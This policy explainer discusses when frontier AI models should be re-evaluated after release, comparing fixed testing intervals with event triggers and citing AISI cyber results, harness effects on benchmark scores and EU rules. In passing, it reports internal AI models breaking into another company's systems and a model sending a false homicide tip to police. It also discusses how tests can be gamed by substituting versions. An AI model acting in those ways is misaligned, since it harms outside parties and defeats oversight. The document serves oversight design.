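# Re-evaluating frontier AI models after release: fixed schedules and triggers in regulation

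## Why a model is tested again after release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing one, a company normally tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or designing a biological weapon. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, and under what restrictions. Re-evaluation means testing the model again after release to check whether the earlier results still hold. A rule can require re-evaluation on a set date, after a specified event, or both.

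The idea of testing a model again after release is older than most of the rules on it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows whether a given model has such capabilities. They expected a model's assessed risk to change after release, and argued that developers should repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards whenever significant new information about the model's capabilities emerges.

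### Terms, and who does what

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluations are run by the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market), by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and by independent external evaluators. In one external evaluation, described in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the biological capabilities of an OpenAI model that went to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio tested a "representative launch candidate", a version meant to stand in for the one customers would get, with OpenAI's biological-risk filters switched off.

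Those filters are safeguards, a term that also covers refusals, account checks and limits on who gets access. Switching them off lets testers see what the model itself can do, but a risk assessment must also account for the safeguards and how they can fail. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. For some kinds of malicious request, two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the work experts needed to get around their safeguards.

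Providers also continue to train models after release. A provider can supply different checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during training, under the same name. A test result therefore applies to the version tested and may not hold for other versions with that name.

Post-market monitoring is the continuous gathering of information about a model's use and effects after release. The provider can see misuse on its own service, and deployers, the companies that build products on the model, see things the provider may not. Monitoring can prompt a re-evaluation but is not itself one, because it records what people have already done with a model, whereas an evaluation tests what they could do. Regulators then decide whether the provider has met its duties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) assigns unsolved problems to each of these parties,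 stage by stage, but leaves out monitoring and review, the stage that includes re-evaluation, to keep the scope manageable.

An assessment made at release can go out of date because the model or its surroundings change, or because better testing finds something the original testers missed.

### The model changes

AISI has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. The model under test starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so success there does not show that the model could attack a well-defended company.

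Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete.

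Ten runs are too few to show precisely how large the change was. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. AISI had made a similar admission in March about another series of cyber tests, writing in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that it had too few samples to estimate true success rates precisely.

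The case for a real difference therefore leans on other results, "Cooling Tower" among them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index the stronger version of Mythos Preview sits about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, while the weaker one is close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. (The index includes AISI's ranges, so this is not wholly separate evidence.)

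According to Epoch AI's analysis, Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, and the weaker one was an internal checkpoint. If so, the partners' model may not have changed between AISI's two reports, and the first published result described a weaker version than the one in use. For anyone drafting a rule, this is at least as hard to handle as a change after release. The remedy for both is to tie each verdict to an identified version and check whether the version now in service is the one tested.

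### The surroundings change

People use a model through software, often called a harness or scaffold, that passes it information, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still access. Improving that software can let an unchanged model achieve more. Cheaper computing has a similar effect, because an attacker with the same budget can run the model for longer.

Whether a model is safe to release also depends on who will use it. A provider may reasonably clear a model for a few dozen vetted organisations but have no good basis for clearing it for the public. Epoch AI thought that wide access to capabilities like those of Mythos would probably force defenders to patch software much faster. A rival's release can also invalidate a provider's decision if it relied on a comparison with what attackers could already get elsewhere.

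A September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how much the harness can affect a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both published on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

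| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, so the fair comparison is between figures in the same row. At the "high" setting, the gap is 45 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra in the adapter with no reasoning effort still beat Astra in the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

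The two results from these games show how much a score can change when only the supporting software changes. They come from a single day, so they cannot show a change over time, and the games do not measure danger. Readers also easily lose track of the set-up. Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. A re-evaluation with the same mistake would show a large gain in capability that was partly due to a change of software.

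### Testing improves

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability with methods such as prompting, tools, further training and more computing time. When elicitation is weak, the model scores low and appears less capable than it is.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave an early estimate of how much ability such methods can add. They sorted the techniques into five types: teaching a model to use tools, better prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). They compared the techniques by "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much computing power the original training would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use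 a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

Most of the techniques the paper surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper reported no new experiments and little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were narrow, and the models are now several generations old, but such techniques can still improve a model after release. Because they are cheap, people other than the provider can apply them, so the paper suggested a "safety buffer" in which protective measures begin at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous.

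More recent work shows the effect in tests that governments use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines what happens when evaluators let a model work for longer. AISI expresses ability in its cyber tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. One recent frontier model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when evaluators raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. AISI argues that if a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the result is only a lower bound. An attacker could afford runs of this length, since a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average in AISI's March study.

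Raising the token limit improves scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised token limits on seven benchmarks well above the usual levels. Average scores rose by nearly 12 percentage points on FrontierMath (hard mathematics, tested with only 12 problems) and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and HealthBench, a medical one, the gain was about 0.3 points. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide much more of this year's model's ability.

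When a model scores higher on a later test, it is not always clear whether its surroundings have changed or the test has improved. A workable test is whether users already had the stronger set-up when the model was first tested. If they did, the first test fell short, as it clearly did for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, about a month after the model's limited release, OpenAI's staff looked into its poor results on ARC-AGI-3. They found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the higher figure. But ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used those settings,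 so customers had been using a more capable system than the one in the official results.

Tests also become too easy over time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Mythos Preview, for example, solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt, even at 2.5 million tokens. Repeating a test like that six months later would produce full marks again and would not show whether the model, or anything around it, had become more dangerous. A useful re-evaluation may need tasks that did not exist at release.

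### Fixed schedules and triggers

A fixed schedule requires re-evaluation by a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A trigger is a specified event or measured value that makes a re-evaluation due, such as a new checkpoint, a serious incident or a benchmark score above a threshold.

The main practical difference between a fixed schedule and a trigger is that a trigger depends on someone noticing an event, recognising it as the kind the rule describes, and telling whoever is responsible for the test. A scheduled test requires none of this, and an inspector can check its date against a calendar. The distinction is hard to maintain in strict logic, since a drafter can write "six months have passed" as a trigger. The EU Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, uses both methods and includes a six-month rule.

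Some reasons to retest a model are easier to notice than others. A provider knows when it puts a new checkpoint into service, so it can easily apply a trigger tied to that act, but an outsider who sees only the name "Mythos Preview" may not know that anything has changed. If a stranger writes a better harness for the model, nobody is obliged to tell the provider. A capability that earlier tests missed is even harder to notice. Anderljung and colleagues recommend reassessing a model once significant information appears, but this works only if somebody has looked for that information. With GPT-5.6 Sol, somebody looked because a low score puzzled the company's own staff. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is good news for a provider, so it is much less likely to make anyone look again.

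## Setting a fixed interval for re-evaluation

A fixed schedule matters most for dangers that nobody has reported, since no event will prompt a test for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one company 10% for how often it evaluates its models. The company had promised a new risk assessment for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The paper objected that this condition depends on staff noticing a jump in capability, which by then may be larger than the company's precautions can handle.

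A fixed date also prevents the provider from choosing when the evaluation happens. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that companies may be more willing to invite a review when they expect a good result. They add that regular reviews show whether a company has fixed earlier weaknesses, and that evaluators can plan for these reviews and reuse the same access and security arrangements. The paper is about embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, mainly to examine how the company uses AI internally. Most of its reasoning about timing also applies to tests of released models.

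Regular tests in a standard form also let evaluators compare results over time. To keep results comparable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow cyber suite, but it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A scheduled re-evaluation therefore needs two runs. One repeats the original set-up, and a clearly higher score suggests that the provider has changed the model. The other uses the best current tools and elicitation. If only that score rises, the model is probably the same and either its surroundings or the testing has improved.

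Supporters of regular testing disagree on how often it should happen. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lightweight risk assessment about every three months, accounting for new techniques for enhancing the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which covers checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies, notes that annual reviews are standard in many industries but warns that infrequent reviews may not keep up with frontier AI. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap until evaluators can be present continuously.

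### Repeat testing without renewal

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for frontier models, based mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A new regulator would have to approve the evidence for a model's safety before the provider could release it. According to the report, certificates "need not require regular renewal" given how fast the frontier moves, presumably because a newer model with its own certificate would soon replace the old one. However, it also proposes that the regulator and the provider run periodic capability evaluations after release, using the most advanced elicitation available.

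The two positions are compatible because renewal and re-evaluation assign the burden of proof differently. When a certificate expires, the provider has to prove its whole case again or leave the market. With periodic evaluation, the certificate stays valid unless new tests turn up something that undermines it. This takes less work for both sides, and a backlog at the regulator does not force a sound model off the market.

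*Certified Safe* gives no interval for these evaluations, and if a certificate has no expiry date, nothing happens automatically when a provider delays a test. A drafter could solve this with a rule that suspends the certificate when the provider misses the evaluation date, without requiring a full new application. The argument that models are quickly replaced also fails for any model that customers keep using for years.

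### Calculating the best interval

Frequent tests cost money, and infrequent ones leave dangers in place for longer. Engineers have studied the same trade-off since at least the 1970s for equipment whose failures show up only when someone inspects it. A simple version of their calculation needs three quantities:

- c, the cost of one test
- λ (lambda), the average number of dangerous changes a year, whether in the model or in what people can do with it
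- h, the expected harm per year from each such change until someone finds it

Let T be the interval between tests, in years. Testing then costs c/T a year. If a change is equally likely to arise at any time between two tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. The expected harm per year is therefore λ × h × T/2, and the total yearly cost is

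C(T) = c/T + λhT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero. Solving for T gives

T* = √(2c / λh)

At this interval, yearly spending on tests equals expected yearly harm. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives a more general rule that reduces to the same formula when the failure rate is constant.

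As an invented example, suppose that a test costs $2 million (c), that a dangerous change arises once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and that each change does $64 million of expected harm a year until it is found (h). Then 2c/(λh) is 4/32, or 0.125, and its square root gives an interval of 0.354 years, or about 4.2 months.

That assumes a perfect test. If a test finds an existing problem with probability p, the first test still comes after T/2 on average, but each miss adds another full interval. The average number of misses is 1/p − 1, so the average delay is T × (1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

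T* = √( c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)) )

This matches Kaio and Osaki's result for imperfect inspections that take no time. With p = 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, the best interval falls to about 2.45 months. The table shows the yearly cost, in millions of dollars, of several intervals in the invented example.

| Interval | Testing | Expected harm, perfect test | Total, perfect test | Total, test that finds half |
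|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24.0 | 1.3 | 25.3 | 28.0 |
| 2.45 months | 9.8 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 4.24 months | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 50.0 |

The choice between a three-month and a six-month interval hardly matters if the test is perfect, but if the test misses half the problems, six months costs about 40% more than the best interval. Drafters should therefore find out how good the test is before debating the number of months.

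The formula for imperfect tests also assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting a new ability, which is often untrue. If no task in the suite uses the ability, the suite will miss it every time, however short the interval. Likewise, the official harness that held down GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have done so no matter how often anyone ran it. Only a better test can fix this kind of miss.

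### The inputs nobody knows

Only c is reasonably easy to estimate, since providers and evaluators know what their tests cost. Nobody knows λ, and estimating it would take a long series of repeat tests on the same released models. The two AISI results for Mythos Preview provide only one comparison, which may not reflect a change in the version customers used. A fixed schedule would gradually produce the missing data, which is a reason to start with an interval that is only roughly right. Evaluators could roughly estimate p by testing a model in which someone else has hidden a known ability and seeing how often they find it.

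The hardest input to estimate is h, because it includes catastrophes that have never happened. The square root softens the effect of a wrong guess. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long, and using the longer one costs only 25% more. But guesses about catastrophic harm can differ by far more than a factor of four. In the example, raising h from $64 million to $64 billion shortens the best interval to about four days, while cutting it to $640,000 lengthens the interval to three and a half years. People who disagree about how often to test a model may simply disagree about how much harm it could do, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement because it takes the harm as an input.

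A regulator can set an interval without putting a price on harm. Nakagawa (1980), writing about standby electric generators, chose inspection times that keep the probability of an undetected failure below a fixed limit. If dangerous changes arise in a model at a constant rate λ, the probability that at least one has arisen by the end of an interval T is 1 − e^(−λT). With λ = 0.5 per year, a limit of 10% gives an interval of about two and a half months, and an interval of six months allows a probability of about 22%. The regulator still has to estimate λ and choose the limit, but such a limit is easier to debate in public than a dollar figure for a catastrophe. If even the failure probability is unknown, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives the minimax schedule, the one with the lowest worst-case cost.

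The simple formula also leaves out the time a test takes, which can be weeks for a frontier model, and the time the provider takes to fix a problem once a test reveals it. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss failures, whatever the pattern of failures. The extra precision is of little use to a regulator while λ and h are guesses.

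### Six months against the pace of progress

A common argument for short intervals is that AI improves quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that frontier models' time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. On this view, much would change between tests even if a regulator tested every six months.

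The estimate is moderately uncertain. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 2.8 and 2.3 times in half a year. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, a factor of about 2.1 in half a year, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's own estimate three months earlier was 8 months, or a factor of 1.7. The two models it tested after February, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend.

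However, these figures all compare new models with older ones, so they do not measure how much a model changes after release. An unmodified model does not become more capable when a rival releases a better one. The formula requires λ, and the doubling time is not an estimate of it.

Rapid progress may even make an old model less of a concern. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases risk compared with what people could do without it. Once stronger models are widely available, an old one may add little risk. But if only vetted organisations can use the stronger models, the old one may still be the best tool a criminal can get.

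The pace of progress is more useful for deciding how often evaluators need new tests. Models can become too capable for a test suite to measure, as Mythos Preview did with AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks, so a six-month rule should specify when evaluators must replace old tasks as well as when they must run the tests. The doubling time also matters more where a provider regularly deploys new checkpoints under an old name, because "the model" is then partly a series of new models.

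### Objections to a fixed date

Charnock and colleagues include cost in their case against frequent reviews, but the first evaluation is often the expensive one. *Certified Safe* points out that most of the cost of automated tests lies in building them, so repeating them may be fairly cheap. The low cost of AISI's cyber runs is consistent with this. Repeating tests that depend on expert testers or staff interviews saves much less, so a sensible rule would not require all of these tests at every date.

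Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, sent one person for three weeks to examine part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later investigated an incident at OpenAI in which internal models had broken into another company's systems. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If every provider needed outside tests at the same time, there might be too few people to do them properly.

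A schedule can help here because evaluators can plan for known dates, but only if the interval is counted from each model's release. Tests then fall throughout the year, whereas a single annual deadline for the whole industry would bring them all at once. If a routine test takes an expert away from a more urgent one, c should also include the value of the work left undone, which lengthens the best interval.

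Routine tests may also stop finding problems once models become too capable for them. The rule can call for new tasks and also require evaluators to report whether the test could have found a problem. For example, they could report whether scores were still rising at the token limit or whether the model had already reached the top of the scale. A clean result should not count towards compliance if the test could not have found a problem.

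A predictable date also lets companies prepare for an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company could tidy its documents or influence how staff behave, which *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* calls "review-time behavior". *Certified Safe* notes that Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI provider could similarly give testers a different version from the one customers use, or delay a risky upgrade until the day after a test so that it runs for almost a full interval before the next one.

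Surprise tests reduce these opportunities and only modestly increase the delay in detecting a dangerous change. If tests are six months apart, such a change goes unnoticed for three months on average. If evaluators instead pick a random day within each six-month period, the average rises to three and a half months, and the provider can no longer time an upgrade with any confidence. Tests at completely random times, averaging one every six months, would raise the average delay to six months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses unannounced inspections, as do food and drug regulators.

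Charnock and colleagues caution that surprise visits to an AI company would be burdensome, since it may need time to vet evaluators and arrange supervision. Testing a released model is easier, because an evaluator can open an ordinary customer account and start without telling the provider. This also solves part of the substitution problem, since the evaluator uses the same service as everyone else. Tests with the safeguards switched off still require the provider's help. For those, *Certified Safe* suggests that regulators repeat a sample of the provider's experiments without saying in advance which ones, and build their own private tests.

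The remaining objection is that danger can arise between scheduled evaluations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that quarterly reports on systems that change continuously may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present all the time, much as the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Both papers are mainly about AI that companies use internally, where nothing forces them to keep a version stable. The argument for continuous scrutiny is weaker for released models, because customers want stability and providers usually make changes in distinct steps. It still applies to changes in outside tools. Permanent evaluators also cost more, and Charnock and colleagues admit that long familiarity with a company could compromise their independence.

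A shorter interval reduces the gap but cannot close it. Other signs of trouble may appear before a scheduled re-evaluation. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models this situation, with failures detected either through their symptoms or through an earlier inspection. Intervals can be longer when such signs supplement the schedule than when scheduled re-evaluations have to catch every problem.

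### Short tests, full tests and clean records

Some scheduled tests can be lighter than a full evaluation. Anderljung and colleagues intended only a lightweight assessment at their three-month interval. *Certified Safe* would let a provider adjust a certified model to fix a security or safety problem without taking it off the market. A sample of the tests would then be repeated, depending on how significant the change was. The EU Code of Practice also has both lighter evaluations and full reassessments, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

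Whether adding a short test lowers the total cost depends on why that test misses problems. In the invented example, a full test every 4.2 months brings the yearly cost of testing and expected harm to $11.3 million. Suppose the regulator instead requires a full test once a year and a short monthly test that costs $200,000 each time and finds half of the problems. Testing then costs $4.4 million a year. If each monthly test has an independent 50% chance of finding any given problem, the tests find most problems within a month or two, and the total cost falls to about $8 million.

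But suppose half of all problems are ones the short test can never find. Those go undetected until the annual full test, six months on average, and the total rises to about $13 million, more than under the original schedule. A regulator should therefore allow long gaps between full tests only if someone has checked which problems the short test catches. Varying the short test's tasks from month to month would also help, because an unchanging test keeps missing the same problems.

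Intervals can also lengthen when nothing goes wrong, which rewards providers for good results and frees evaluators for other work. Anderljung and colleagues proposed something similar for models whose first assessment found no severe risk but left considerable uncertainty. A regulator could reclassify such a model as posing no severe risk if no clear evidence of one had emerged after perhaps 12 months of careful monitoring.

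A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If dangerous changes arise on average once every two years, a model has a 37% chance of going two years without one, so four clean half-yearly tests are little evidence that the model is safer than assumed. Ruling out that rate at the usual 95% level would take about six clean years, assuming perfect tests, and few frontier models are likely to stay in use that long. Providers with weaker tests will also have cleaner records, because their tests miss more changes. The kind of test a model has passed is therefore a better reason for a longer interval than the number of tests it has passed.

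The interval can shorten as well as lengthen. In *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024), the date of each inspection depends on what the previous one found. In the worked example, the first inspection comes after 3,000 hours. If it finds no deterioration, the next comes 3,000 hours later. If it finds deterioration below the level that calls for replacement, the amount determines the next date, with a minimum gap of 1,000 hours. The equivalent for an AI model would be to test it sooner when a score has moved closer to a danger threshold without crossing it.

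A regulator could also vary the interval with the model's age. In Kaio and Osaki's rule, the frequency of inspections is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so doubling the rate shortens the interval by about 29%. In their example, equipment becomes more likely to fail as it ages and lasts 200 time units on average. The best schedule had its first inspection after about 123 units, followed by gaps of 77, 70 and 67. AI models may not follow this pattern. Outside tools improve as a model ages, but the first months of public use may bring the most surprises, in which case the early intervals should be the shortest.

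Elaborate schedules may not be worth the trouble. Kaio and Osaki compared the best schedule with three simpler approximations, and the most expensive approximation cost less than half a percent more. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for a single component, inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the estimated probability of failure passes a fixed threshold works about as well as following a computed optimal plan. Both studies assume that the engineer knows how the component deteriorates. A regulator who lacks that knowledge about AI models has even less reason to prefer a complicated schedule to a plain interval that anyone can check.

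## Defining triggers for re-evaluation

Unlike a fixed schedule, triggers direct testing to the models that seem to need it. If a provider had ten older models on sale, a half-yearly schedule would require twenty tests a year even if nothing had happened to any of them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice on severe risks, accepts that providers need not duplicate earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

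Triggers can also prompt re-evaluation sooner than a fixed schedule, because a provider that learns of a danger can start testing within days. If the provider is planning the change itself, it can test beforehand. Under the Code, when a deliberate change to a model calls for a new assessment, the provider must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 97% agreed that AI labs should keep evaluating released models for dangerous capabilities in light of new information. The difficulty is writing a trigger that someone will notice has been met and that an inspector can check.

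### What can set off a trigger

The easiest event to define is a change that the provider makes to the model. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a light assessment before any "large" update, but conceded in a footnote that the term needed a more precise definition. One solution is to count any change to the model's parameters as an update, then use a short, fixed set of tests to decide whether it is large. An inspector can verify whether the parameters have changed if the provider records a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) of every version it puts into service. For the tests, the rule has to state the number of attempts as well as the size of the rise in successes that makes an update large. A rise from three successes in ten to six in ten could be chance, as with AISI's results for Mythos Preview, but a rise from 30 in 100 to 60 in 100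 almost certainly could not.

A trigger for changes in access or tools should measure who may open an account, which tools the model can operate, how many tokens it may spend on a task, and whether customers can fine-tune it. The provider controls all of these on its own service, but it learns late, if at all, about new harnesses that outsiders build. For the provider's own service, the clearest rule requires a re-evaluation before the provider offers any tool, token limit or class of customer that the last evaluation did not cover. This rule would expose mismatches like the one with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose customers already had settings that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness lacked. The rule should be strictest when a provider publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

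Changes in use are harder to define because customers cause them gradually. The provider may notice that blocked requests about pathogens have doubled, and a deployer may notice that hospitals have started to rely on its product. A simple count of blocked requests is misleading because it will probably double if the number of users doubles, even if nobody behaves differently. An enforceable trigger therefore uses a rate, a baseline and a period. For example, a re-evaluation might be due if, for four weeks in a row, the share of requests blocked for involving pathogens is at least twice its average over the first three months after release. Those figures are arbitrary, and a regulator would have to revise them as it learned how much the rate normally varies.

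The Code requires a provider to send an initial report of an incident to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The victim is often the first to notice an incident, and the provider may not know that its model was involved, so the deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

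These deadlines apply to reporting an incident, not to testing the model again. An incident may also require the provider to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for that update and the reassessment behind it. A drafter who wants a prompt re-evaluation has to set a separate deadline for it.

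A near miss causes no harm, so a list of harms does little to define one. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions an Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. Even if a tip like that hurts nobody, it may reveal a tendency worth testing for. Drafters can define near misses by the safeguard that failed, such as when a model reaches a system outside its test environment or acts without required approval. Most such events will appear only in the provider's logs.

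Outsiders also find things the provider missed, such as a new way around the safeguards. No provider can retest a model for every claim on social media, so a workable rule would count only findings detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The provider would then have a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to refute the finding in writing or begin a re-evaluation, and if it did neither, the finding would stand.

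An alert from a regulator or a scientific body is the easiest trigger to enforce, because it is a dated document that an inspector can confirm without measuring anything. In the EU, according to the European Commission, the 60 independent experts on the AI Act's scientific panel are tasked with alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, the Act's term for the most serious and far-reaching ones. The AI Office can also act without an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information from a provider, and that if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

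A regulator may notice a pattern across several companies that none of them could see alone. But if it sends a provider a vague alert, the provider has nothing to test. A fair rule would require the alert to name the model, describe the suspected risk and state what kind of result would confirm or rule out that risk.

### "Reasonable grounds" or a number

The Code requires a new assessment when a provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", and it lists examples. The alternative is to set a numeric threshold on a specific measurement, such as a 50% success rate on a particular cyber range.

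A numerical trigger is easier to apply because any employee can see that a score has crossed it, and an inspector needs only the test log. But drafters can set numbers only for dangers that someone has foreseen, and a provider can try to keep a score just below the line. Numbers also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most strictly regulated class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that this threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but might cover hundreds within a few years. The threshold determines which models the rules cover, not when to retest them, but a trigger based on a benchmark score could go out of date in the same way.

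A "reasonable grounds" trigger covers dangers that nobody foresaw, and a provider cannot avoid it by keeping a score just below a threshold. But it leaves unclear when the duty begins. An inspector who thinks a re-evaluation was due in March has to show what the provider knew in March, then argue that a reasonable provider would have acted on it. Staff who are busy with the next release have an incentive to interpret an ambiguous sign as harmless, and they may leave no record of having considered it.

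The best rule combines listed thresholds with a general standard. Crossing a threshold would automatically count as reasonable grounds, and the general standard would cover everything else. A provider could still argue that a particular crossing was a false alarm, but only in writing and by a deadline.

The Code already requires each Model Report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's safety argument would no longer hold, so providers must write some of their own triggers before release. Regulators should insist on conditions that an inspector can check, such as "the model completes 'The Last Ones' in more than half of 50 attempts, with 100 million tokens each". A condition such as "the model's cyber capabilities increase significantly" adds almost nothing to the general standard.

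### Comparing dates, triggers and both

A simple calculation shows how much scheduled tests and triggers each contribute. Suppose a model stays on sale for 18 months and a dangerous problem is equally likely to arise at any point in that time. Scheduled tests take place every six months and find any problem that already exists. Triggers catch 70% of problems, on average a month after they arise, and miss the rest. Suppose also that withdrawing the model ends the danger.

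With dates alone, a problem goes undetected for half an interval on average, which is 3.0 months. With triggers alone, the problems they miss last until the model is withdrawn, nine months later on average, so the overall average is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 months

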